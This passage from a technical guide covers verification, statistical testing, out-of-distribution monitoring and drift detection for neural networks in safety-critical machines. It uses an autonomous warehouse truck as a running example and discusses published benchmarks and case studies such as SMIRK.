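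Better methods track the relation between distance and speed, but most still cover only a fixed number of steps. To cover unlimited time, engineers can try to prove that a barrier function, like the one in the guardrail's safety filter, never becomes negative. They can often state this as a property of a single step that an ordinary verifier can check. In the 2025 competition, one benchmark combined such functions with simple controllers that had two to six input variables. α,β-CROWN proved six of the twelve problems and refuted the other six. Fink and colleagues describe finding a valid barrier function for a large network as an open research problem.

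### Requirements that do not fit an input region

Requirement N1 limits the truck's proposed speed when a person is near its path. To prove that the network meets it, engineers would need a formula for the set of all camera images that show a person within 8 metres. With such a formula, they could detect people directly and would have little need for the network. They can prove local robustness for a recorded image of a person, but that proof does not cover an image of the same person one step further to the left.

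The regions in existing benchmarks can be extremely small. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 problems in the MetaRoom benchmark, where networks recognise objects in rooms while the camera moves by a distance on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. A truck driving at 1 m/s moves about 33 millimetres between two frames, more than 3,000 times as far.

Researchers can cover larger changes by placing a second network, an image generator, in front of the first. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark in which a generator draws the view from a taxiing aircraft and a controller uses that view to steer. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Several tools solved all 60 problems in the benchmark. Such a proof covers only the images that the generator can draw, which may not include, for example, a visitor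 in a grey coat.

### Rounding and wrong proofs

Most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but the truck's processor rounds. Suppose a neuron computes the proposed speed by adding 16 terms of 0.0936 each. The exact sum is 1.4976, so a proof that the proposed speed stays below 1.5 m/s can be correct. If the processor rounds each term to 0.094, the sum is 1.504, and the speed proposed on the real truck exceeds the limit. Ordinary floating-point errors are much smaller, but they can still push a result from just below the limit to above it.

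In the 2025 competition, some counterexamples violated a property on one computer but not on another. For 2026, the organisers specified the software for checking counterexamples and accepted those whose outputs fell short of a violation by up to 0.0001. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no such rule can settle borderline cases for every implementation.

Engineers can allow for rounding by proving a stricter property. If the deployed network's output never differs from the exact result by more than 0.01 m/s, proving a limit of 1.49 m/s guarantees a limit of 1.5 m/s on the truck. As the previous section explained, a sound bound on that difference is hard to obtain. Engineers can instead use a verifier that includes rounding in its bounds. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, does this for ordinary processors, according to its developers, but the truck's chip may round in a different order.

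A verifier can also report a proof of a false property. One of the 2025 benchmarks contained 50 problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, so every property in it was false. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, claimed to have proved 12 of them, and CORA, which came fourth, claimed to have proved 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its own team had designed the benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues hope to eventually require each tool to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check. Until then, engineers who rely on a proof should confirm it with a second verifier.

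### What sampling can and cannot replace

SobolBox, another tool in the competition, uses sampling instead of proof. It tests points spread evenly over the input region, searches around those with the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these reports as high-confidence but unsound. In one benchmark, each property stated that a small network correctly classifies every point in a 30-dimensional region. SobolBox reported that 795 of the 1,080 properties held. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 647, so at most 433 could have been true, and at least 362 of SobolBox's reports were wrong.

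Sampling is much better suited to estimating how often a network fails in normal use. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define the failure rate of a classifier as

G = Σ P(x) · [1 if the network is wrong on x, otherwise 0]

where P(x) is the probability that input x occurs in operation. This corresponds to the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, so engineers can compare it with the rates that the standard sets for conventional parts.

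The definition makes the failure rate depend on the warehouse as well as the network. Suppose the truck's network fails in 20 per cent of encounters with crouching people and in 0.1 per cent of all others. If one person in 1,000 is crouching, the overall failure rate is about 0.12 per cent. In a warehouse with low shelves, where one person in 20 is crouching, the same network fails in about 1.1 per cent of encounters, roughly nine times as often.

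Bensalem and colleagues divide G into parts. One part comes from imperfect training and another from an architecture that cannot represent the right function. Developers can reduce both by improving the model. A third part remains even for the best possible model, because the inputs do not determine the answer. For example, if two people who label the truck's images disagree about the safe speed in a dark aisle, more training will not resolve the disagreement, but a clearer labelling rule or a better camera might.

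### How many tests a claim needs

If a network fails with probability p in each independent test, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, engineers need enough tests to bring this probability down to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

| Claimed failure rate | Tests without a failure | Time at one test per minute |
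|---|---|---|
| below 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| below 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 5.7 years |

The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were p or higher, a test run of this length without a failure would occur at most one time in 20. The calculation also assumes that the tests reflect operating conditions and that the developers have not used them for training.

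A network that meets N1 can easily fail a short test of this kind. N1 allows failures in up to 1 per cent of frames, but a network that fails in 0.7 per cent has only about a 12 per cent chance of passing 300 independent frames without an error. The engineers should therefore plan a larger test and allow some failures. If they see 7 failures in 1,000 independent frames, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.3 per cent, which is too high to claim that N1 is met. With 70 failures in 10,000 independent frames, the limit falls to about 0.85 per cent, which is low enough to support the claim.

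Repeated attempts weaken the evidence from a passed test. If developers submit 20 networks in turn, all with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, and give each one 3,000 new tests, each network has a 5 per cent chance of passing with no failures. The chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent. Reusing the same 3,000 images is worse, because developers who have seen the failures can correct the network's errors on those images and leave its errors on similar ones. They need new test data after such a correction, and a record of all earlier attempts.

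### Why video frames are not independent

At 30 frames per second, the truck's camera records 3,000 frames in 100 seconds. If one person in a high-visibility vest stands in a bright aisle throughout, those frames provide hardly more evidence about the network than a single photograph would, because a network that handles the first frame correctly will probably handle the next one too.

Statisticians estimate the number of independent tests that such data are worth with the formula

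n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of frames in each encounter and ρ is the correlation between the results of frames from the same encounter. Suppose the 3,000 frames come from 20 encounters of 150 frames each, and ρ is 0.9. The frames are then worth about 22 independent tests. Even without a failure, they support only a claim that the rate is below about 14 per cent, instead of 0.1 per cent.

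Engineers can avoid estimating ρ by counting each encounter as one test, which also fits the hazard better. If a network misses one frame in 100 and the misses are spread evenly, the truck may always slow down in time. Another network with the same per-frame miss rate may miss a person in every frame of one encounter in 100. N1 does not distinguish between the two networks, so the truck also needs a requirement on whole encounters.

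Similar frames can also make test results misleading. If the developers shuffle all their frames and set aside a tenth for testing, almost every test frame will have a near copy in the training data, so a network that has memorised those scenes will appear to generalise. The developers should put each recording entirely in either the training set or the test set, and preferably reserve complete days or buildings for testing. Encounters within one building still share its lamps and floor, so even a thousand of them provide little evidence of how the network will perform in other buildings.

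### Results for each condition

A test set completed without failures may include very few examples of a dangerous condition. If only 30 of 3,000 independent encounters involve a crouching person in dim light, passing all 30 supports only a claim that the failure rate in that condition is below 10 per cent. Separate results for each condition, like those that revealed the runway network's weakness at night, therefore require enough tests in each one.

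Showing a failure rate below 1 per cent takes 300 clean tests for each combination of conditions. For the truck's earlier test plans, this means:

- 2,700 tests for the nine combinations of the pairwise plan;
- 8,100 for the 27 combinations that cover every group of three settings; and
- 24,300 for all 81.

With 81 separate claims at 95 per cent confidence, about four could pass by luck even if the network only just failed the requirement everywhere. To have 95 per cent confidence in all the claims together, engineers can divide the permitted 5 per cent chance of error by 81. Each combination then needs about 740 tests without a failure, or about 60,000 altogether.

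Running the same number of tests in each condition overrepresents rare conditions, as balanced training data does. To estimate the failure rate in operation, the engineers have to multiply each condition's failure rate by how often the condition occurs and add up the results.

### What generalisation bounds deliver

Learning theory offers formulas that limit the gap between a network's measured error and its error on new inputs from the same source. One of the simplest is Hoeffding's inequality. With probability 1 − δ over the choice of n independent test samples,

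true average error ≤ measured average error + B·√(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

where no single error is larger than B. For the rate of failed frames, B is 1. With 70 failures in 10,000 tests and δ = 0.05, the formula adds 1.2 percentage points and gives a limit of 1.9 per cent. The limit of 0.85 per cent calculated above is lower because that method uses the exact distribution of failures.

The inequality is more useful for average errors, such as that of the helicopter weight estimator. The estimator's measured error on 2,110 samples was 1.9 per cent of maximum take-off weight. The team required a tolerance of 5 per cent of that error, or 0.095 percentage points, with 99 per cent probability. If no single error exceeds 20 per cent of maximum weight (an invented figure), the inequality guarantees only that the true average error is at most 0.66 points above the measured one. Guaranteeing 0.095 points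 would take about 102,000 independent samples. Even with the wider margin, the upper limit on the average error would be about 2.6 per cent, which is below the permitted 3.15 per cent.

Theory is much less useful when developers rely on the training data alone. Training selects one network from many candidates, and a simple bound has to hold for all of them, which adds the logarithm of the number of candidates to ln(1/δ). A network with a million 8-bit weights has 256 to the power of a million possible settings, and the logarithm of that number is about 5.5 million. With 52,000 training images, as in Hawkins's example, the upper bound on the true error rate is 730 percentage points above the measured rate, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. Reducing the gap to one point would take about 28 billion images.

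Researchers have found tighter bounds that account for the weights training produces, but Bensalem and colleagues note that much of the theory applies only to far simpler models, such as linear ones. For the truck, a separate test set takes less work and gives a clearer answer. Both the bounds and the test results assume that inputs in service come from the same distribution as the samples. If the operator replaces the warehouse's lamps, neither gives a limit on the error under the new lamps, however large n was.

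## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Engineers cannot retest the truck every time the warehouse changes, but they can add a monitor that checks each camera frame as it arrives. Most such monitors look for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the data the developers used to train and test the network. These inputs are hard to detect reliably, and even a monitor that detected them all would miss some of the network's errors.

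### Outside the domain, unlike the training data, or simply wrong

An input can lie outside the operating domain, differ from the training data, or lead the network to a wrong answer. People often treat these as the same problem, but each can occur without the other two:

| Situation | Outside the domain | Unlike the training data | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck drives onto a ramp that its domain excludes. The training data include recordings from that ramp, and the proposed speed is right. | yes | no | no |
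| The operator paints the racks green. The domain allows any colour, no training image shows green racks, and the proposed speed is right. | no | yes | no |
| A person crouches in dim light. The training data contain hundreds of such images, but the network proposes full speed. | no | no | yes |

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by which of these problems they address. A tilt sensor and a simple rule can detect the ramp, and engineers can verify that rule like any conventional code. To detect the green racks, a monitor needs a statistical description of the training images. The crouching person is the hardest case because the truck has no correct speed to compare with the network's output, so a monitor can only check the network's outputs and internal values for signs of an error.

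Training data do not always match the operating domain either. Dario and colleagues checked a public set of 12,212 runway images against the domain they had defined for a landing system, and only 64 per cent lay inside it.

### How monitors score an input

A typical monitor calculates a score for each input and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) lists about 20 scores, many of them variations on a few ideas.

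Suppose the truck's network also classifies the view ahead as clear, a person or an obstacle. Its last layer computes a number z for each class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

**Softmax confidence** is the largest of these shares, and a low value triggers the alarm. If the three numbers are 6, 2 and 1, the confidence is 97.6 per cent. It is also 97.6 per cent if they are 1, −3 and −4, because softmax depends only on the differences between the numbers. The confidence is therefore just as high for the smaller numbers, even though they may come from a view that resembles none of the three classes.

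The **energy score** keeps the information that softmax discards:

E = −T · ln Σₖ exp(zₖ/T)

With the constant T set to 1, the energy is −6.02 in the first case and −1.02 in the second. A higher energy suggests an unfamiliar input.

**Feature distance** uses the outputs of a layer near the end of the network, which form a list of numbers h called features. The Mahalanobis distance D measures how far these lie from their average μ in the training data, relative to their usual spread:

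D² = (h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ)

The matrix C describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a deviation of 0.5 is ordinary for the first but is five standard deviations for the second. Monitors often calculate an input's distance to each class's average and use the smallest distance. A simpler method draws boxes around the training features and raises an alarm when a new input's features fall outside them.

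**Reconstruction error** requires an autoencoder, a separate network that compresses an input and then tries to restore it. Developers train it on normal images, so it should restore unfamiliar ones less well. For an image with n pixel values x and a restored version x′, the error is

R = (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

**Ensemble disagreement** compares several networks that the developers trained separately for the same task. It suits the truck because it works directly on proposed speeds. For M networks with proposals v and an average proposal v̄, the variance is

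s² = (1/M) · Σ (vₘ − v̄)²

If five networks output 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6 and 4.0 m/s, the standard deviation s is about 1.0 m/s. If the last one outputs 1.5 m/s instead, s falls to about 0.06 m/s. However, networks trained on the same images can all make the same mistake, in which case s is small even though the outputs are wrong.

### Memory and time on an embedded computer

The scores differ greatly in cost:

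| Score | Extra memory | Extra work for each frame |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence or energy | almost none | one exponential for each class |
| Mahalanobis distance with 512 features | about 1 MB for the matrix | about 260,000 multiplications for each class |
| Reconstruction error | a second network | one run of that network |
| Disagreement among five networks | four more networks | four more runs |

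An autoencoder can take up most of the time available for each frame. *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) reports timings on a Jetson Nano, a small computer with a GPU. The autoencoder took 27 milliseconds per image and the object detector took 48. The truck's camera delivers a new frame every 33 milliseconds. The autoencoder's total time, including decoding the image and passing data between programs, was 82 milliseconds, so two thirds of the delay came from outside the network.

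*Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much careful programming can speed up a monitor. The monitor marks unfamiliar pixels in road and railway scenes by comparing image features with 19,000 stored reference points. The original version processed only 4.26 frames per second on a Jetson AGX Orin, a more powerful embedded computer, because part of the calculation ran on the main processor. Moving that part to the GPU raised the rate to 16.1, and compiling the whole program for the hardware raised it to as much as 75, above the target of 25.

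The conversion also caused an error like those described earlier for deployed networks. With 16-bit numbers, one compiled operation gave results almost unrelated to the original results on the embedded computer, although it worked on a desktop GPU. De Martino and colleagues had to replace the operation. Engineers therefore need to compare the deployed monitor with the original, as they do for the network it monitors.

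Microcontrollers often lack the memory for an ensemble. *TCUQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor that runs the network only once per input. It keeps a short history, 16 frames in the image tests, and checks whether the network's features and answers change abruptly. The paper reports that the monitor typically needs 50 to 60 per cent less memory than ensemble methods and runs 30 to 45 per cent faster. Some alternatives did not fit on the smaller of the two test boards.

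The design has a drawback for safety because its threshold follows recent scores and a controller limits how often answers are rejected. If the warehouse lamps became permanently dimmer, the threshold would adapt, and the alarms could become rarer while the network kept making errors. A fixed threshold would avoid this but would raise more alarms.

Such results are hard to compare across studies. The review *Real-Time Machine Learning for Embedded Anomaly Detection* (2025) found no standard benchmark that measures detection quality together with delay, memory and power. *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices* (2026) recommends reporting at least the device, clock frequency, number format, peak memory and end-to-end delay.

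### AUROC and the false-alarm rate at 95 per cent detection

Researchers usually test a monitor on a set of familiar images and a set of unfamiliar ones. The most common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image u gets a higher alarm score S than a randomly chosen familiar image f, with ties counted as half:

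AUROC = P(S(u) > S(f)) + ½ · P(S(u) = S(f))

A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The other common measure is the false-alarm rate at 95 per cent detection, or FPR95. Researchers set the threshold so that 95 per cent of unfamiliar images trigger an alarm, then measure the share of familiar images that also trigger one.

The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that no operator would accept. Suppose monitor A scores 95 per cent of the unfamiliar images above every familiar image, and the rest below every familiar image. Monitor B scores all the unfamiliar images above 95 per cent of the familiar ones but below the remaining 5 per cent. Both have an AUROC of 0.95. Monitor A can detect 95 per cent of the unfamiliar images without any false alarms, while monitor B detects nothing until the operator accepts false alarms on 5 per cent of the familiar images.

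FPR95 would distinguish A from B, but its value depends on which unfamiliar images the researchers collected. A threshold that caught 95 per cent of those images may catch a much smaller share of other kinds of unfamiliar images in service.

Both measures also depend on which pixels are evaluated. Road benchmarks usually include only those on the road and pavement. Under that restriction, one of de Martino and colleagues' models had an FPR95 of 1.81 per cent. When every pixel in the same scenes was counted, its FPR95 was 70.49 per cent, because the model also raised alarms for much of the surroundings. If the truck's engineers evaluated only the floor of the aisle, they could likewise overlook false alarms from the racks.

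### How many alarms are right

At 30 frames per second, the truck's camera records 108,000 frames an hour. A monitor with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would raise 1,080 false alarms an hour. Even if each alarm triggered only the guardrail's speed cap rather than a full stop, the truck would be almost useless.

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 accounts for how rare unfamiliar frames are. If π is the share of unfamiliar frames, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are right is

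π·d / (π·d + (1 − π)·f)

Suppose one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the monitor detects 95 per cent of those but raises false alarms on 5 per cent of the others. In a million frames, it would detect 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raise 49,995 false alarms. Only about 0.2 per cent of its alarms would be correct, and staff would soon learn to ignore them. For about half the alarms to be correct, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent, which is still about 11 false alarms an hour.

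### Waiting for several alarms in a row

Engineers can reduce false alarms by reacting only after several alarms in a row. If the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent and false alarms are independent from frame to frame, the probability of three in a row is one in a million. The 1,080 false alarms an hour would then fall to about one every nine hours.

Waiting for three alarms in a row delays the reaction, however. If the monitor detects an unfamiliar scene in 95 per cent of frames, it takes 3.3 frames on average to raise three consecutive alarms, compared with 1.05 frames for a single alarm. The extra delay is about 0.08 seconds, in which a truck at 5 m/s travels 0.38 metres. If the detection rate is only 70 per cent, the extra delay is 0.17 seconds and the distance about 0.8 metres. If the monitor is relied on to slow the truck, the reaction time in the braking formula must include this delay.

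The gain is also much smaller for video, because neighbouring frames resemble each other. Suppose the false-alarm rate is still 1 per cent, but each false alarm has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another in the next frame, perhaps because a reflection on the floor stays in view. The 1,080 alarms then form about 108 episodes, and about 87 last for at least three frames, so waiting for three alarms in a row removes only about a fifth of the interruptions. Engineers can measure the benefit by replaying hours of recorded driving and counting episodes instead of frames.

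### SMIRK, an emergency brake with a monitor

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for a network with such a monitor. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a car simulator. When its radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a network of about 7.5 million weights checks the camera image for pedestrians. If it detects one, the car brakes.

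SMIRK's monitor is an autoencoder that checks each detection and rejects anything unlike the pedestrians in the training data. It is meant to prevent "ghost braking", in which the car brakes hard for an object that is not a person, so an alarm cancels the braking. A false alarm can therefore stop the car from braking for a pedestrian, whereas on the warehouse truck it causes a needless stop.

The developers generated all the images in the simulator, using eight human figures and five geometric shapes. They trained the network and autoencoder on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, and added cylinders as examples of other objects. The final verification used a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, cubes and pyramids, none of which had been used during development.

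The developers needed several attempts to make the autoencoder work. When they gave it the whole image, the background dominated the error and the shapes hardly stood out. They therefore passed it only the area around each detection. They set the threshold at a mean squared error of 0.004, which rejected about as many validation images as there were outliers. The monitor remained unreliable at close range, so they switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

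On the verification images, the monitor rejected every cube and pyramid, but it also rejected many pedestrians:

| Verification result | Network alone | Network with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| False detections within 80 m | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians within 80 m | 210 | 2,972 |
| Misses of the construction worker, all distances | 54 | 2,600 |
| Misses of the businesswoman, all distances | 74 | 87 |
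| Misses of the child, all distances | 4,126 | 4,329 |

Without the monitor, SMIRK made false detections in 0.21 per cent of images, above its limit of 0.1 per cent. With the monitor, the rate fell to 0.015 per cent. Misses within 50 metres rose from 0.18 to 3.2 per cent of images but stayed below the limit of 7 per cent, and Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements.

The construction worker accounts for 92 per cent of the additional misses, which the average does not show. Borg and colleagues report this figure for "male pedestrians", but the worker was the only man in the verification data. All the additional misses occurred within 50 metres. If about a third of the images at that range show the worker, the system missed him in roughly 8 per cent of those images, more than the limit for pedestrians as a whole. In their log of known errors, Borg and colleagues list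 hidden pedestrians, distant children and the monitor's weakness at close range, but not the worker.

The likely reason is that the autoencoder had never been trained on anyone dressed for construction work. The worker was unlike the training data but was inside the operating domain and easy for the network to recognise, so the monitor removed mostly correct answers.

The system tests were more reassuring. The car braked in all four basic scenarios with the worker. It began braking on time in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the person started only 15 or 20 metres away. Four scenarios are too few to show how often the monitor would cancel a necessary stop, and results from a simulator with plain shapes and little variation show even less about real roads. The safety case is still unusually useful because it is detailed enough for outsiders to find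 this problem.

### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

A standard out-of-distribution test would count an alarm for the construction worker as a success, because he was unlike the people in the training data. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that engineers should instead judge a monitor by whether it rejects the network's wrong answers and accepts its right ones, whether or not the input resembles the training data.

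Their first argument is that nobody can say exactly where unfamiliar inputs begin. When they brightened ordinary photographs by factors of 2, 3 and 4, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7 per cent to 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 per cent respectively. If a factor of 2 already counts as unfamiliar, a perfect detector rejects about four right answers for every wrong one.

The other is that networks also make errors on familiar inputs. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector by telling it whether each image was familiar, and measured how many of the network's errors it would catch in 54 test scenarios. In most of the scenarios with new kinds of objects, it missed more than 7 per cent of the errors. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones. Real monitors also ranked differently depending on whether the researchers scored them on detecting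 unfamiliar inputs or errors, so a developer who chose one by its out-of-distribution score could miss the one that detects errors best.

The argument also led to a small improvement. Monitors usually learn what is normal from all the training images, including those the network gets wrong. Leaving those out raised the share of errors caught by one box-based monitor from 75 to 77 per cent, with almost no change in precision.

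The argument is convincing for comparing monitors on labelled images, but less helpful for situations that nobody has photographed, because no one can count the network's errors there. The network may also be right about a very strange image by luck, so a cautious engineer may want an alarm anyway. The truck's engineers should therefore use errors caught as the main measure and also record how the monitor responds to strange scenes that the network gets right.

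### Three monitors on runway images

Dario and colleagues applied this measure to a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They combined three monitors. A position check tested whether the aircraft was within its permitted approach path. An image check compared brightness, colour saturation and two measures of detail with those of the training images. A box-based monitor examined the network's internal features.

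The network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the 2,212 test images:

| Monitor | Wrong results rejected, share of all images | Right results rejected, share of all images |
|---|---|---|
| Position check | 4.6% | 15.9% |
| Image check | 4.1% | 15.0% |
| Box-based monitor | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% |

The three monitors mostly caught different errors, so combining them helped, but together they still caught only about half of the errors, and three out of four results they rejected were correct. Dario and colleagues say that monitors that reduce availability this much are not ready for safety-critical systems. The image check was deliberately simple, and other methods may do better, but the network was also small and made many errors. A monitor for a more accurate network would have fewer errors to catch, so an even larger share of its alarms could be false.

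*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a further check for errors that such monitors miss. An image can look normal and produce a confident result even though the network has not detected the features its answer should depend on. The proposed monitor discards the answer if those features are not active. Developers first have to establish which features matter.

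### Why no score works everywhere

A detector learns only from familiar data but has to recognise unfamiliar data of any kind. This is difficult partly for mathematical reasons. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that, in general, no algorithm can approach the best achievable performance for every kind of unfamiliar data under consideration, even as the amount of training data grows without limit.

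One obstacle to detection is that unfamiliar inputs can overlap with familiar ones. For example, some camera images of a life-size cardboard figure may be identical to images of a real person, and no algorithm can tell identical images apart. Even without overlap, detection can be impossible, because the familiar data do not determine where the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs lies. Fang and colleagues show that, for common fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10 to the power of 740,000 possible grey images of 640 by 480 pixels, so the result does not guarantee that detection can be learned from a realistic amount of data.

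The theory is more encouraging when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. For example, a monitor could learn to recognise that the truck has left the building. Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers need different detectors for different situations. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) weakens the requirement by letting the amount of data needed depend on the situation, and several of the negative results then become positive. This helps a safety case only modestly, because engineers may not know in advance which situation they face or how much data is enough.

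*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticises scores based on uncertainty and feature distance because neither property is the same as unfamiliarity. A network can be uncertain about a familiar input, such as a dark aisle where even people disagree about the safe speed, and its features for an unfamiliar object can be close to those for a familiar one. Li and colleagues find that larger models, more data and combinations of the two kinds of score do not remove this mismatch.

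Recent benchmarks support this. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that leading methods that adjust a network's internal values perform inconsistently across datasets and models, and that some fail when the layer before the output can produce negative values. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, found that detectors relying on a single signal are fragile when someone alters images to mislead the network. Their method combines energy with two tests of how easily the network's answer changes. On altered images, it had the best average AUROC among the 15 methods they compared it with, and it was competitive on ordinary benchmarks. However, the alterations were not designed to mislead the detector as well, and a detector with a good average AUROC can still raise too many alarms an hour.

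### Building a test set of unfamiliar inputs

Researchers often take their unfamiliar images from another public dataset. A monitor on the truck could easily distinguish photographs of frogs from warehouse aisles, but this would reveal little about its value in the warehouse. The engineers should start from the hazard analysis and the edges of the operating domain, and collect:

- places that the truck could reach by mistake, such as the loading yard;
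- new objects in a familiar aisle, such as a cleaning robot or a fallen sheet of plastic;
- camera faults, such as a scratched lens or poor focus;
- harmless changes, such as green racks and new work clothes, which show how often the monitor rejects right answers; and
- many hours of ordinary driving, to count false alarms.

For each image, testers should record whether it lies inside the operating domain and whether the network's answer was right. They can then report the errors caught, the errors missed and the right answers rejected, separately for images inside and outside the domain.

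Engineers must test the monitor on different kinds of anomalies from those they used to tune it. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) examines how to choose a threshold when future threats are unknown, as they usually are for an embedded product. If engineers tune the monitor on orange cones and blue drums, it may learn to react to strong colours and then miss a grey pallet jack on a grey floor. According to Li and colleagues, adding more known anomalies to the training data does not solve this problem.

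SMIRK's developers followed this rule by tuning on cylinders and verifying on cubes and pyramids. All three are plain geometric shapes, though, so the result gives little reason to expect the monitor to reject a plastic bag or a deer.

In the runway experiment, the image check's performance varied widely between kinds of anomaly. Under strong image noise, the check caught every error, but only because it rejected every image. Under moderate frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 38.6 per cent of the images, and the check caught only about 16 per cent of those errors. The truck's engineers can look for such gaps by tuning the monitor several times, leaving out a different kind of anomaly each time and testing on the one they left out. The worst of these results is a better guide than the average to how the monitor will handle the next unknown anomaly, although it may perform even worse.

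## Domain drift and degradation in service

A monitor that checks one frame at a time can miss a slow change. If a warehouse's lamps lose a little brightness every week, no single frame looks unusual, but after two years the network may be working in light that its developers rarely tested. Engineers can detect the change by comparing many frames recorded over days or weeks. They also have to find the cause, because old lamps, a dirty lens and worn brakes need different repairs.

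### Drift in the warehouse and ageing in the truck

Domain drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. Let X be the scene in front of the truck and Y the correct output for it. P(X) describes how often each scene occurs, and P(Y | X) describes which outputs are correct for a given scene. Drift changes these probabilities, while ageing changes the truck itself:

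| Change | What it alters | Example on the truck | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each scene occurs. The correct output for each scene stays the same. | Taller racks make the aisles darker. | Test in the new conditions and retrain if necessary |
| Label shift | How often each correct output occurs. The scenes that belong to it look the same. | A new work schedule brings ten times as many people into the aisles. | Recalculate the failure rate and adjust thresholds |
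| Concept drift | The correct output for a given scene | The site lowers the permitted speed near people from 1.5 to 1 m/s. | Relabel the data and retrain |
| Ageing sensor | The recorded image of a given scene | Dust scratches the lens. | Clean or replace the part |
| Worn actuator | The machine's response to a given command | The brake pads wear down. | Replace the part and reduce speed until then |

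Label shift can cause more failures even if the network is as good as before. For example, a network that misses a fixed share of people will miss ten times as many when ten times as many appear.

The categories can overlap. Worn brakes are a form of hardware degradation, but they also cause concept drift for the network, because the safe speed for a given view falls while the camera images stay the same.

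### Comparing a window of inputs with a reference

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of measurements could plausibly come from the same source. The truck's engineers could apply one, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, to image brightness:

1. Before release, they store the average brightness of n = 1,000 frames from normal driving.
2. In service, the truck collects a window of m = 200 new values.
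3. For every brightness level, the program calculates the share of values below that level in each set, and finds the largest difference D between the two shares.
4. It raises an alarm if D > 1.36 · √((n + m)/(n·m)).

The constant 1.36 gives a false-alarm probability of about 5 per cent for each window. The threshold here is 0.105. If 20 per cent of the reference frames but 34 per cent of the new frames have a brightness below 80, D is at least 0.14, so the program raises an alarm.

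The test assumes independent values, so the truck should take one frame from each trip down an aisle instead of 200 frames in a row. It also compares only one quantity at a time. Engineers can run it separately on each feature from one of the network's later layers, but 32 independent tests, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, have an 81 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5 per cent by 32 corrects for this but raises the threshold to about 0.147, so the tests miss smaller changes.

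Large samples make the test too sensitive. With 100,000 values in each set, the threshold for a single test falls to 0.006, and the test would detect a change in brightness too small to affect the network's performance.

### Adding up small changes with CUSUM

A slow change may stay below the threshold in every window. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they become significant. Let zₜ be the number of standard deviations by which the average brightness on day t falls below its normal value. The sum starts at zero, and each day the truck calculates

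Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

The allowance k stops ordinary variation from building up, and the truck raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, a run might look like this:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.3 |

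The alarm comes on day 9, although no single day was more than 1.5 standard deviations below normal. The engineers would run a second sum, of deviations above normal, to detect brightening as well.

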